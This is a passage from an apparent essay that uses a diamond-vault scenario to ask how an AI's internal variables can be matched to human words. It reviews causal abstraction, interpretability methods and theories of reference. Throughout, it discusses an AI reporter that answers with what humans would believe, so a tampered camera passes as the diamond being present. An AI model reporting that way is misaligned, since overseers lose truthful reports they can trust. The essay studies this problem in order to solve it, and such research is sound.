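Another map sets D to 1 if there is a diamond anywhere in the vault. Moving the diamond from the pedestal to cell 2 leaves D at 1 but makes the video go blank. The simple model would need an equation that gives both V = 1 and V = 0 when D is 1 and T is 0, so this map fails in the same way as total cholesterol. Developers who had only seen the diamond on the pedestal or gone from the building could not have told the two maps apart by observation.

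The test is harder to pass when D summarises many atoms, because every arrangement that counts as D = 1 must have the same effects on the other variables. A lattice of carbon atoms one micron across is diamond, but no ordinary camera would show it, so a function that only checks for the lattice isn't an exact match for D in the vault model. The function would also have to check the size of the stone.

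### When the match is only approximate

Fakes cause a similar problem. Suppose a cell can also hold moissanite, which looks the same on video. Putting moissanite on the pedestal sets D to 0, so the simple model predicts a blank video, but the video shows a stone. The variable "something on the pedestal looks like a diamond" would match exactly, because the only effect in this model is what the camera shows. If we add a scratch test that only diamond passes, that variable no longer matches either, and the simple model needs a variable with three values: diamond, moissanite and empty.

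In practice, few simple models are exact. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure the distance between the results of the two routes and take the largest distance over all contexts and interventions. If it is at most α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction. For the grid with moissanite, if we define the distance as the number of simple variables that differ, the largest distance is 1, because only V is wrong.

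They also define an average distance, weighted by how likely each detailed intervention is. When someone sets a thermostat to 70°F, for example, we can ignore the possibility that one corner of the room is superheated and the rest frozen. For the vault, though, an average could hide a dangerous mismatch. If a thief leaves moissanite in 1% of thefts and nobody tampers with the camera, the average distance after removing the diamond is only 0.01. But the vault's search looks for plans that produce a good video, so it may well find one in which the thief leaves moissanite.

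### Swapping values between two runs

Nobody can try every intervention on a large neural network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the theory by testing a manageable set of them, called *interchange interventions*. Each one copies part of a network's internal state from one run into another. To test whether some activations hold D, one would:

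1. Choose two inputs, a *base* (say, a scene with an empty pedestal) and a *source* (a scene with a diamond).
2. Run the network on the source and save the activations that are supposed to hold D.
3. Run it on the base, but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
4. Work out what the simple model would output if D had its value from the source and everything else came from the base.
5. Check whether the network's output matches.

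*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such pairs for which the outputs match.

This assumes that a particular set of neurons holds D. Networks often spread a variable across many neurons that also carry other information. *Distributed alignment search*, introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, looks for a direction in the space of activations instead. It rotates the activations, swaps the first k coordinates, and rotates back:

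h′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h_base + P R h_source].

Here R is the rotation, I leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts R by gradient descent until the network's outputs after a swap match the simple model's as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed.

For example, suppose two neurons store D and an unrelated variable E as h₁ = D + E and h₂ = D − E. The base has D = 0 and E = 1, so its activations are (1, −1). The source has D = 1 and E = 0, so its activations are (1, 1). We want to give the base the source's value of D without changing E, which would make the activations (2, 0). Replacing the base's first activation with the source's changes nothing, and replacing the second changes E as well as D. A 45-degree rotation separates the sum of the neurons, which depends only on D, from their difference, which depends only on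 E. Taking the sum from the source and the difference from the base gives (2, 0).

### What the method has found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested small networks on two tasks and found perfect matches for variables that stood for equality and for entailment between words. But the entailment variable, unlike the equality variable, turned out to consist of parts that just recorded which words the network had seen.

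*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known application to a larger model. The researchers asked Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters, whether a price fell between two bounds, and compared four simple models of how it might compute the answer. The one that best explained Alpaca's behaviour used two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price was above the lower bound and one for whether it was below the upper bound. A model that compared the price with the midpoint of the range did much worse.

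*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the method and reports that the language model Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts, such as months of the year, by ordinary base-10 addition. Searching for a variable can take a lot of computation, because developers may have to fit a separate rotation at each place in the network where the variable might be. *PLOT* (2026) proposes narrowing down the places first by comparing the effects of interventions on the simple model with the effects of interventions at many places in the network.

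In these tasks, unlike in the vault case, the experimenters knew the correct price range and could compute every intermediate value, so they could say what each swap should do.

### Any algorithm in any network

A rotation is a restrictive kind of map, and the theory doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction the test is empty. Any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network, provided that:

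- there are at most countably many possible inputs;
- each input produces a different internal state at every layer;
- at every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

The result covers interventions that set variables to values some input would produce, as interchange interventions do. It should hold because a flexible enough map can do the algorithm's computation itself. If each input leaves a distinct trace, the map can identify which inputs the swapped parts came from, look up what the algorithm would output, and select an internal state that leads the network to output it.

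Their experiments suggest that this also happens in practice. In their task, a language model reads about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and has to name the recipient. With a non-linear map, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained models with random weights. They also matched it to the fully trained 31-million- and 70-million-parameter Pythia models, which had failed to learn the task. A 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly perfectly on this model from the start of its training, while a linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

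### Which maps to allow

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues advise this if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy, and there is growing evidence that networks store some things non-linearly.

Putnam raised this worry in the 1980s, before causal abstraction was developed. He argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, could count as running any program if we may pair its physical states with the program's states however we like. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard return to this argument and ask whether to limit the translations we allow. They think the best way to approach the question is through generalisation and prediction. If a network really runs an algorithm, knowing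 the algorithm should help us predict what the network will do in new cases.

One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. Accuracy dropped sharply when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in the data used to fit the map. So new inputs may expose a map that works by lookup. But they also found that non-linear maps often did well on unseen data, so generalising to similar inputs isn't enough.

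Even linear maps can mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a normal English language model with an added neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. Nothing else in the model uses this neuron. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron with this direction, so that swapping in a female subject seems to make the verb plural, although gender never affects verbs in this model.

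To see how, let the extra neuron be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let the verb's direction be −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. The sentences about a man and a woman then have the coordinates (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). If we replace only the man's component along the direction halfway between the two axes with the woman's, both of his coordinates rise by 1, to (0, 0.5), and the next verb becomes "are". The rotation has carried information from a direction that has no effect on the model's output into one that does.

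Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found such *parasite features* in networks trained on subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for finding a variable that the network uses. Similarly, a predictor might contain an unused trace of whether the alarm had gone off, and a search could attach that trace to whatever controls the forecast label, producing what looks like a variable for theft.

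### D and B under the same test

Suppose we avoid all these problems, and a network computes each of the vault model's five variables in its own neuron. We want to know which neuron matches the human variable X, "the diamond is there". In the simplest human model, X determines the label, so L = X. If nobody tampers with the camera, matching X to D and matching X to B both pass exactly, because removing the diamond changes the label to "no", and so does changing the belief.

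Adding tampered scenes helps only if we also change the human model. Suppose D and T are independent and each is 1 in half of the scenes, and we draw base and source scenes at random. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy in each case.

| Simple model | How we set X for each scene | Tampered scenes | Swapping D | Swapping B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = X | whether the diamond is there | none | 100% | 100% |
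| L = X | whether the diamond is there | half | 75% | 75% |
| L = X | what the human said | half | 75% | 100% |
| L = max(X, T) | whether the diamond is there | half | 100% | 75% |

In the second row, swapping D gives the wrong label if the source has no diamond and someone has tampered with the *base* camera, which happens a quarter of the time. Swapping B gives the wrong label equally often, when the source has no diamond and someone has tampered with the *source* camera. Using human labels to set X breaks the tie in favour of B, as we would expect from the screening-off result.

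Only the last row favours D. In that row, the simple model includes tampering, and we know the true values of D and T in every scene. Developers can arrange this for tampering they stage themselves, which makes it a useful test. They can't do it for tampering they don't understand, because they wouldn't know what the simple model should predict. Requiring generalisation wouldn't rule out B either, since a variable for what people believe still predicts what they say.

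### What history adds, and what it gains

Even when the human model is detailed and accurate, abstraction compares variables only by their causes and effects. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that relabelling a model's variables is always an exact transformation. This causes no problem when there is only one vault, but suppose the owner's neighbour has an identical vault, with its own diamond, camera and viewer, and the predictor models both. A map that sends the owner's D, T, V, B and L to the neighbour's variables passes every test that the right map passes. To know which diamond the owner is asking about, we need to know which one she has owned and talked about.

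The same goes for kinds. If an AI's model covered both Earth and Twin Earth, and Oscar's model of water in 1700 included only that it fills lakes and quenches thirst, then H2O and XYZ would match it equally well. The causal standard picks H2O because of the history of the word "water" on Earth. It likewise picks D over B because people have applied "diamond" to stones, and rarely to anyone's state of mind.

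Abstraction can in turn rule out candidates that history leaves in. Suppose every stone in the groundings was in London. The stones would all fit "diamond in London, or moissanite anywhere else" as well as they fit "diamond". But we can make that disjunction true by putting a diamond on a table in London or a piece of moissanite on one in Paris, and only the diamond will pass the scratch test. No single equation can give the test result from whether the disjunction is true, so the disjunction fails as total cholesterol did. "Diamond" does determine the result, at least for stones large enough to test. The majority rule for groundings needed a way to tell a shared nature from a mere disjunction, and abstraction provides one if the model includes an effect that differs between diamond and moissanite.

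Causal matching won't settle every case. A mined diamond and a laboratory-grown one of the same quality do equally well in a scratch test, so a model with no variable for price or origin will treat them as one kind. Someone has to decide which effects to include. In the grid, "looks like a diamond" matched best when only the camera was included, and nothing finer could pass until the scratch test was added. When the developers write down that diamonds show up on video and scratch other stones, they are already giving the AI part of a description of diamonds.

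## Theories that combine causes with descriptions

Developers who tell an AI that diamonds scratch other stones are relying on a description as well as on causes. Philosophers have combined causes and descriptions in two ways. In a *hybrid theory*, causal contact with samples supplies the candidates for a word's referent, and a description that people associate with the samples selects one of the candidates. In *causal descriptivism*, a description alone selects the referent, but the description mentions the causal link, as in "the stuff that people's use of 'gold' goes back to".

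Devitt and Sterelny offered a hybrid theory to answer the qua problem. Someone who points at a tiger and names it thinks of it, perhaps without noticing, as a member of some animal species. That thought rules out the tiger's stripes, its shape and the side facing her as what the name refers to. Only the people who ground the word need this thought. Those who pick the word up later can know as little about tigers as Kripke's ordinary man knows about Feynman, so Kripke's example doesn't refute the theory. Likewise, the description that matters for "diamond" belongs to the miners and jewellers who applied the word to stones, and the vault's owner may never have heard that description.

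### Samples, foils and an inner constitution

In 2000, Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher published a more exact hybrid theory, which Schloeder quotes. For a community that is introducing a word such as "diamond", it works roughly like this:

1. People have a range of samples, which they call diamonds, and a range of *foils*, which they don't.
2. They also have a list of properties that they can check for. Every sample has all of them, and every foil lacks at least one.
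3. Each property of each sample has a total cause, meaning everything that together made the sample have that property.
4. The word refers to whatever has the inner constitution that is part of all these total causes and absent from every foil.

Speakers assume that there is a constitution, but they don't have to know what it is. If there isn't one, the word refers to nothing.

In one example, the samples are cut stones, rough stones and drill grit, and the foils are lumps of graphite and quartz. The listed properties are being solid and being able to scratch topaz. The foils are solid but too soft to scratch topaz.

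| Candidate | Part of what makes every sample hard? | Absent from both foils? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | yes | no |
| A crystal structure of some kind | yes | no |
| A carbon lattice with four bonds per atom | yes | yes |
| A cubic carbon lattice | yes | yes |

Carbon passes the first test because a total cause includes everything that contributed, so we need the graphite to exclude it. The word "inner" excludes the eruption that brought the stones to the surface. But the last two candidates still tie, as they did when the causal procedure used no description, because neither the samples nor the foils include lonsdaleite. The description doesn't break the tie because both natures explain every property it lists.

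The theory is also stricter than Kripke's about mistakes, because it requires every sample to have the same constitution, while he required this only of almost all of them. Suppose 30 of a jeweller's 1,000 stones are moissanite. The stones no longer all share a lattice of carbon atoms, but they do all share an arrangement in which every atom has four neighbours, and on that reading moissanite is diamond. A longer list of properties can exclude the moissanite, but any property that people add may also exclude something genuine. For example, adding "the facet edges look single through a magnifying glass" removes the moissanite from the samples, but it also removes diamond drill grit, which has no facets.

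### What a description buys in the vault

Causes alone didn't determine whether the causal procedure should keep D, V or B, but a description can. "The hard mineral that scratches glass" doesn't fit an image on a monitor or a belief. The AI could check this by intervening in its own model to press whatever each variable describes against a sheet of glass, and seeing whether the model predicts a scratch.

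This has an advantage over the earlier proposal to change B or T and watch what happens. The developers don't have to find the variable for tampering first, or foresee every way of tampering, because no picture can scratch glass, however it reached the monitor. Moissanite does scratch glass, though, so it would count as diamond if the description alone fixed what the word refers to. It doesn't count under a hybrid theory, because the description determines only what sort of thing the word refers to, and the lattice that the samples share determines which substance of that sort.

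However, the AI also has to translate the description. Defenders of purely causal theories raise a general version of this problem. If nobody can name tigers without thinking of them as animals, someone must have had a word or concept for animals first, yet children learn "dog" before "animal". In the vault, the problem is that the human simulator in effect translates every sentence by putting "people would believe that" in front of it. People who believed that there was a diamond on the pedestal would also believe that the thing there could scratch glass, so the description fits perfectly under this translation and can't rule it out.

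So a description helps only if the developers have some independent way to find glass and scratches in the AI's model. That may be easier than finding diamonds, since anyone can scratch glass in many ways and both see and feel the mark. But it is still a translation problem, and a longer description won't solve it.

A description can also be false. The Roman writer Pliny the Elder reported that goat's blood softens the stone he called *adamas*. If a community put that on its list of properties for "diamond", no stone would have all of them, and on Stanford and Kitcher's theory the word would refer to nothing. Their requirement that people can check each property makes this less likely, because testing a diamond in goat's blood would have corrected the list. A true description can also leave the word referring to nothing if it is irrelevant. Nearly every diamond in 1900 had come out of the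 ground, but the lattice doesn't explain why the stones were there. With "comes out of the ground" on the list, no inner constitution would help to explain every property.

Kripke's intuitions count against requiring even a modest description. He considered Putnam's suggestion that cats might turn out to be automata, or perhaps demons. If people could name cats only under the description "animal", this discovery would mean that there had never been any cats. Kripke was inclined to say instead that cats would have turned out not to be animals. Philosophers disagree about a similar case in which ornithologists name a new bird, the "Key sparrow", and every specimen turns out to be a machine that a birdwatcher planted. Some conclude that there are no Key sparrows, others that Key sparrows are machines.

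A wrong description may also pick out the wrong thing. If the people who grounded "diamond" had thought of it as "whatever makes that sparkle on the monitor", a thief's screen would fit the description. Descriptions are safest when broad enough that people could hardly be mistaken about them. "A solid thing on the pedestal" already excludes V and B, and is much harder to get wrong than a theory of what diamonds are.

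### Putting the causal theory into the description

Causal descriptivists think that Kripke refuted only one sort of description, the sort that lists a person's famous deeds or a substance's striking features. Kroon, in *Causal descriptivism*, and Lewis both defended this alternative. Lewis's claim was that a description theorist can take over any causal theory that works:

1. Suppose some causal theory is right, so that a word refers to a thing exactly when the two stand in a certain causal relation, R.
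2. Then "the thing that stands in R to this word" fits the word's referent and nothing else.
3. A description theorist can therefore adopt this description, and any case in which it picks out the wrong thing also counts against the causal theory.

Even if Schmidt proved the incompleteness theorem, the description "the man that my use of 'Gödel' goes back to" still fits Gödel. To handle hypothetical situations, the theorist can specify the word's *actual* source in the description. *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023) describes causal descriptivists as trying to preserve the traditional account of meaning by building the causal-historical theory into their analysis of names and kind words.

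Causal descriptivists use this argument to turn Nozick's remark to Kripke into a positive theory, so they have to address Kripke's answer that ordinary speakers wouldn't know any such description. They reply that speakers know it implicitly. A person who has never heard of a theory of reference can still say whom "Gödel" refers to in Kripke's story, and her judgments follow some rule even if she can't state it.

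Critics answer that her knowledge of the rule makes no difference. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the historical link to earlier speakers is enough. If so, a speaker who lost her implicit description would still refer to the same man. This seems right about names that people pick up in passing, and it makes the description unnecessary. It is less persuasive about the person who introduces a word, since her remark counts as naming something only if she has some intention that makes it so.

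The two theories agree on every referent, so the dispute between them matters less for translation than one might expect. They also have the same gaps, since a phrase such as "the source of the word" doesn't settle which cause or which kind is meant. The owner also can't solve her problem by giving the AI the description as an instruction, because a human simulator would treat "the source of the word" as whatever people would believe the source to be. Lewis made a related point against Putnam. He said that a causal constraint on interpretation requires words to really stand in the causal relation to things, and that it isn't enough for a sentence about that relation to come out true.

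If causal descriptivism is right, though, speakers implicitly know the rule for R, which Kripke could not write down, and their judgments about cases should reveal it. Experimenters have been collecting such judgments for more than twenty years.

### What students say about Gödel

Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, gave Kripke's story to undergraduates at Rutgers University and the University of Hong Kong. They analysed the answers of 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants, who all read the story in English. In this version, a student called John uses the name "Gödel", and the participants had to say whether he is talking about the person who really discovered the theorem or the one who got hold of the manuscript and claimed the credit.

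Each participant answered two questions of this type and scored a point for each answer that agreed with Kripke. The Western participants averaged 1.13 out of 2 and the Chinese participants 0.63. An earlier pilot, with 19 students in Charleston and 32 in Hong Kong, found a larger gap, 1.42 to 0.65. Machery and colleagues had expected Westerners to agree with Kripke more often, because psychologists had found that Westerners rely more on causes when they classify things and East Asians more on similarity. But on two questions modelled on Kripke's Jonah case, the groups averaged 1.23 and 1.32, which is not a reliable difference.

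Disagreement within each group matters as much for a translator. The average and spread of the Rutgers scores imply that about 14 of the 31 students agreed with Kripke both times and about 10 agreed neither time. An AI that knew only that its user was an American student could not have predicted her answer with any confidence.

Critics found the question ambiguous. "Talking about" could concern the person John has in mind or the person his word refers to, and a reader could answer from John's point of view or the narrator's. Follow-up experiments showed that an ambiguity in the wording affected Westerners' answers. Later surveys have reproduced the cultural difference with some wordings but not others. Machery and colleagues had warned that the two groups might have interpreted the question differently. In *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, they reply that most of their critics' objections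 miss their main point, which concerns philosophical arguments that take a theory of reference as a premise.

That point belongs to what Hansen, in *Experimental Philosophy of Language*, calls the negative project, which uses variation in people's judgments to challenge how philosophers argue. The positive project, which tries to find out how the words work, is more useful to a translator.

### Is XYZ water?

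The experiments on words for kinds are closer to the vault case. In 1994, the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people how much H2O various liquids contain. They put tea at 91% and salt water at 83%, yet salt water is a kind of water and tea presumably isn't. She concluded that something besides composition affects what people call water. Her result is a problem for the view that "water" applies to whatever contains enough H2O, but less of a problem for the causal theory, on which people can agree that a cup of tea is mostly water and still have a separate word for the drink.

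Putnam's Twin Earth case separates composition from appearance more cleanly. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, gave 600 online participants stories about something on Twin Earth with a different inner structure from gold, tigers or water. In half of the stories, it looked and behaved like the familiar thing. Participants then chose between three statements: that it was water (or gold, or a tiger), that it wasn't, or that there was a sense in which it was and a deeper sense in which it wasn't. The table gives the choices of the 391 participants who answered two comprehension questions correctly, for stories in which the appearance was the same.

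| Word | Is in one sense, isn't in another | Simply is | Simply isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

A quarter of the participants gave Putnam's answer, that XYZ simply isn't water. When the Twin Earth liquid also looked different and was undrinkable, 81% gave that answer.

These numbers probably overstate how many people recognise two senses. Even when neither the structure nor the appearance matched, 15% to 25% of people chose the two-sense statement, perhaps because it sounded thoughtful. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it isn't truly", both a little above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement and don't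 claim to have settled which theory is correct.

They also varied the context for a further 456 people. Some read that a university had to supply water, gold or tigers to science students, others read that a town required permission to use them for such things as a home pool, and the rest read nothing about the setting. People were more willing to call the Twin Earth version by the familiar word under the town's rule than in the science class. The same difference appeared with genetically modified salmon, both among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, mostly at elite universities. Context accounted for only roughly 4% to 7% of the variation in the ratings.

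Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue on similar grounds that kind words have a causal-historical reading and a descriptive one, and that which reading applies depends on the conversation. For example, medieval writers relied on reports about wildebeest when they described the catoblepas, a scaly, bull-like animal with a head too heavy to lift. People tend to deny that catoblepas exist but to accept that catoblepas are wildebeest. The denial fits the descriptive reading, because no animal matches the description, and the acceptance fits the causal-historical reading, because the word traces back to wildebeest.

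Mixed answers could also arise if each person uses the word in only one sense, but some go by structure and others by appearance. This would fit an earlier Twin Earth study that Tobia and colleagues cite, in which the average rating fell near the middle of the scale because some people agreed strongly and others disagreed strongly. But *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012) reports that the same individuals draw on both causes and descriptions, so differences between people can't be the full explanation.

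Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä propose a third possibility in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019). In their three experiments, both appearance and underlying nature were central to whether people counted something as a member of a kind, and these judgments came in degrees. The more a new sample resembled familiar ones, the more willing people were to apply the word. These results count against both a theory with a single hidden criterion and a theory with two senses that each give a definite answer.

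### Opinions about reference and the use of words

A participant who answers such a question is classifying a case or giving her opinion about what a word refers to. Soon after the first Gödel survey, the philosopher Genoveva Martí objected that such opinions are poor evidence, because a theory of reference is about how people use words. Someone may regularly use "Gödel" for the thief and still say, when a questionnaire asks her to theorise, that the name refers to whoever proved the theorem. In *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, Martí extends her criticism to the experiments on kind words.

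Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, accept the objection and recommend *elicited production* as a remedy. In this method, people read a story and talk or write about it in their own words, so that the experimenter can see what they apply the term to. Devitt and Porter allow that some kind terms may refer by description and some by causal history, while others may mix the two or have two meanings.

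The distinction between using a word and giving an opinion about it matters for an AI that learns from human speech, because most of its evidence is use. A jeweller who discovers that a stone is moissanite usually takes back her claim that it was a diamond, asks for a refund and warns her colleagues. Those actions are better evidence of what she means by "diamond" than her opinion about Twin Earth is. Still, the boundary between use and opinion isn't sharp. When a customer asks her whether a lab-grown stone is "really" a diamond, her reply is both an opinion about the word and an ordinary use of it.

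Even if all the evidence were of the right type, it isn't obvious what would count against a causal theory. Cohnitz and Haukioja point out in *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts* that it is unclear which sorts of variation in how people apply a kind word would be a problem for externalism. If two people disagree about whether XYZ is water only because one of them misunderstood the chemistry, they mean the same thing by "water", but they might mean different things if they still disagreed once both knew all the facts.

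### A reporter with two readings of one word

Tobia and colleagues didn't test "diamond", but the closest word they tested is probably "gold". Only 6% of their participants said that the imitation simply was gold, so nearly everyone recognised some sense in which it wasn't. If people treat "diamond" the same way, the word has a sense based on structure, in which moissanite isn't diamond, and for many speakers also a sense based on appearance, in which it is.

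An appearance reading might seem to vindicate the human simulator, but it doesn't. On that reading, "there is a diamond on the pedestal" still requires something on the pedestal that looks like a diamond. In each of these cases, the owner's video shows a diamond:

| On the pedestal | Structure reading | Appearance reading | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Moissanite | no | yes | yes |
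| Nothing, because a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera | no | no | yes |

The experiments therefore do not test the central case. Participants disagreed about how an object's structure and appearance contribute to its kind, but they did not have to decide whether an absent object counts because people think it is there.

For moissanite, the reporter can follow the rule for words with several readings and describe the stone: "It looks like a diamond, but it consists of silicon and carbon." If it has to answer "yes" or "no", the context may show which reading the questioner intends. An owner asking for an insurance claim probably wants to know about the structure, while a director who needs a prop for tonight's play wants to know about the look. But context had only small effects in the surveys, so the reporter should be careful not to infer too much from the setting.

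As with a laboratory-grown stone, the reporter shouldn't turn the competing readings into a number. Even if people's judgments come in degrees, the owner can't tell whether an output of "0.7" means that the stone is 70% likely to be a diamond or that it is certainly a fairly good imitation of one.

The easiest remedy is to ask the owner, before the search begins, whether a perfect imitation would do. From her answer, the AI learns which question she will be asking. Because she answers before any plan exists, the AI cannot have already selected a stone that fits only one reading.

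## Artifact, social and evaluative words

The owner can say in advance whether a perfect imitation of a diamond would be acceptable, because a diamond has a carbon lattice that an imitation lacks. It is less clear what an imitation camera would lack if it did everything a camera does. Cameras, like thefts and harms, may have no underlying nature. Without one, the samples are only a list of things people have already called by that word, and the causal procedure can't extend the word to anything new.

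Putnam had a fallback for such words, but it is awkward for the vault because it counts a convincing fake as the real thing. If the liquids people call "water" had turned out to share nothing important except their look, taste and so on, he said, then anything with enough of those features would have been water. He thought some diseases were like this, because their typical cases share only a cluster of symptoms, whereas cases of tuberculosis share a cause.

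### Cameras and vaults

Putnam nevertheless claimed that most nouns, including words for artifacts, work like "water". He borrowed a story from Rogers Albritton in which people cut pencils open, find nerves and organs inside, and later watch the pencils spawn. Putnam argued that if all pencils turned out to have always been organisms, we could say so without contradicting ourselves, so "pencil" can't simply mean an artifact for writing with. And if our pencils are artifacts while the lookalikes on Twin Earth are organisms, we would say the lookalikes aren't pencils. He concluded that "pencil" refers to whatever has the same nature as the normal local examples. He allowed that people might also use the word for whatever meets a single criterion, and say that there had never been any pencils.

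The philosopher Stephen Schwartz objected that someone who means "a thin stick for writing with" can apply "pencil" to organisms that fit that description. He also denied that pencils have a nature in the way that water does. *Pencils Have a Point* (Marconi 2013) develops his best argument. Suppose pencils turn out to be alien spying devices, and we only imagined writing with them. We would still need something to write with, so we would put graphite into wooden sticks and call those the real pencils. The old description would still guide our use of the word, even though it had never fitted the things we had been calling pencils.

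Cameras seem to support Schwartz. A film camera and a digital one have little in common inside, and people would call a new device a camera if it did the same job. But the job can't be all that matters, because a broken camera is still a camera. Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, explains this by what makers intend. On her view, something is an artifact of a certain kind only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make one. The maker must also have a substantive idea of what such a thing is, and that idea must largely match the idea of some earlier makers, if there were any. A potter has still made a cup if it leaks, but not if the clay flies off the wheel.

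Suppose the owner asks whether a camera is pointing at the pedestal. On Thomasson's view, the answer can be "yes" if the thing on the wall is a camera with a dead sensor. The answer is "no" if it is a plastic dummy made to deter thieves, or a motion detector whose signals the AI has learned to turn into pictures, even though the motion detector would serve the owner better than the broken camera. "Vault" has the same problem. A bank vault turned into a wine bar may still be a vault, but it is not a safe place for a diamond. The owner needs to know whether the picture depends on what is on the pedestal and whether the door keeps people out, and the AI can answer both questions without deciding what the nouns refer to.

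An AI that does translate the nouns is in much the same position as a Martian imagined by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith. The Martian finds a doorstop, knows nothing about doorstops, and coins the word "glug" for the kind of thing it is. Kornblith held that "glug" refers to doorstops. Marconi replies that the object is also a block of iron and a possible weapon, and that nothing the Martian did makes "glug" refer to doorstops rather than to one of these other kinds. The Martian could use "glug" to mean "whatever its makers took it to be", but then he is deferring to their idea of it. Thomasson accepts that outsiders can refer to artifacts this way, if someone else has an idea of what the artifact is.

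For artifact words, the third step of the causal procedure should lead the AI to people's purposes. Marconi thinks users' purposes may matter more than makers'. He points out that an alien who didn't eat through its mouth might study forks closely and still take them for ritual objects. Some artifact words may not even have a shared purpose behind them. English speakers count armchairs as chairs, while French speakers don't call a *fauteuil* a *chaise*, and neither group is mistaken about the furniture. By contrast, every tablet of aspirin contains the same compound, so "aspirin" works much like "water".

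This gives human thoughts a role they didn't have for "diamond", but a limited one. The thoughts of people who make and use cameras help determine what a camera is, but the owner's beliefs when she looks at her monitor don't determine whether there is a camera on the wall.

### Theft and consent

Money depends on human thought even more than cameras do. Thomasson, building on work by Searle, holds that something is money if and only if it meets conditions that a community collectively accepts as sufficient for being money. The community therefore can't be wrong about whether those conditions are sufficient, though it could be wrong about any condition it had set for being gold. This holds only for sufficient conditions and only for the community as a whole, so an outsider can be wrong about all of them.

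Legal words such as "theft" seem to work in the same way. In English law, for example, theft is dishonestly taking someone else's property with the intention of permanently depriving them of it. The law could have defined theft differently, and then different acts would have been theft. But whether a particular act meets the definition doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a courier says he is taking the diamond to be cleaned and then sells it, he has stolen it even if everyone still believes his story.

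In some cases, though, the conditions include what people accept. Thomasson notes that a couple can't marry unless they, the official and the witnesses all accept that the couple is getting married. Consent likewise depends on someone's state of mind. If a thief shows the guards a forged letter from the owner, the guards and anyone watching on camera would believe that she consented, but she didn't. To correctly answer whether she consented, the AI has to consult a variable for what the owner agreed to. It couldn't answer if a rule stopped it from ever reading variables for human mental states.

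The owner may also misunderstand the word she uses. In Tyler Burge's 1979 thought experiment, a man who has had arthritis in his joints for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and personal history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. There, what he tells the doctor could be true. The two cases differ only in how other people use the word, so what the man means by it depends partly on their usage.

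Suppose the owner thinks any taking without permission is theft, and her nephew has borrowed the diamond for a party without asking. If she means "theft" as lawyers do, the answer to "Has there been a theft?" is "no". That answer alone would mislead her badly, so the AI should add that her nephew has the diamond and plans to return it tomorrow. The AI may also have to ask which community she means to defer to, because legal definitions differ between countries.

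Whole communities can misdescribe their own practices too. The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguishes the *manifest* concept, which people think they are applying, from the *operative* concept, which best fits what they actually do. Imagine a hospital whose rules say that patients consent only if they understand the treatment. Its staff record consent whenever someone signs a form, and of the last 1,000 patients who signed, 700 did not understand the treatment. If we apply the majority rule to the hospital's records, "consent" refers to signing. Haslanger's distinction helps describe the hospital's practice, but an overseer who asks whether patients consented probably wants to know about the gap between signing and understanding. The AI should tell her that all 1,000 signed and 300 understood.

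Some social facts, such as Thomasson's examples of racism and recessions, need no accepted rule. Both depend on what people think and do, but a society could have either one without anybody having a concept of it. An economist can therefore discover what recessions are like much as a chemist studies water, so the causal procedure should suit "recession" better than "money".

### Moral Twin Earth

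In 1988, Richard Boyd proposed that moral words also get their referents causally. He took goodness to be a cluster of things, such as friendship and health, that satisfy important human needs and tend to support one another. On his account, a word refers to a property if the causal links between them tend, over time, to make what people say with the word more nearly true of that property. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons summarized this as the claim that each moral word refers to the one natural property (one that the sciences could study) that causally regulates how people use the word.

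They then imagined Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" and "right" to praise, criticise and decide what to do, just as we do, but a different property regulates these words. Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, uses net happiness as the property on one planet. On the other, it is passing Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle. With those properties, the argument runs:

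1. Suppose that each moral word refers to the natural property that alone regulates its use.
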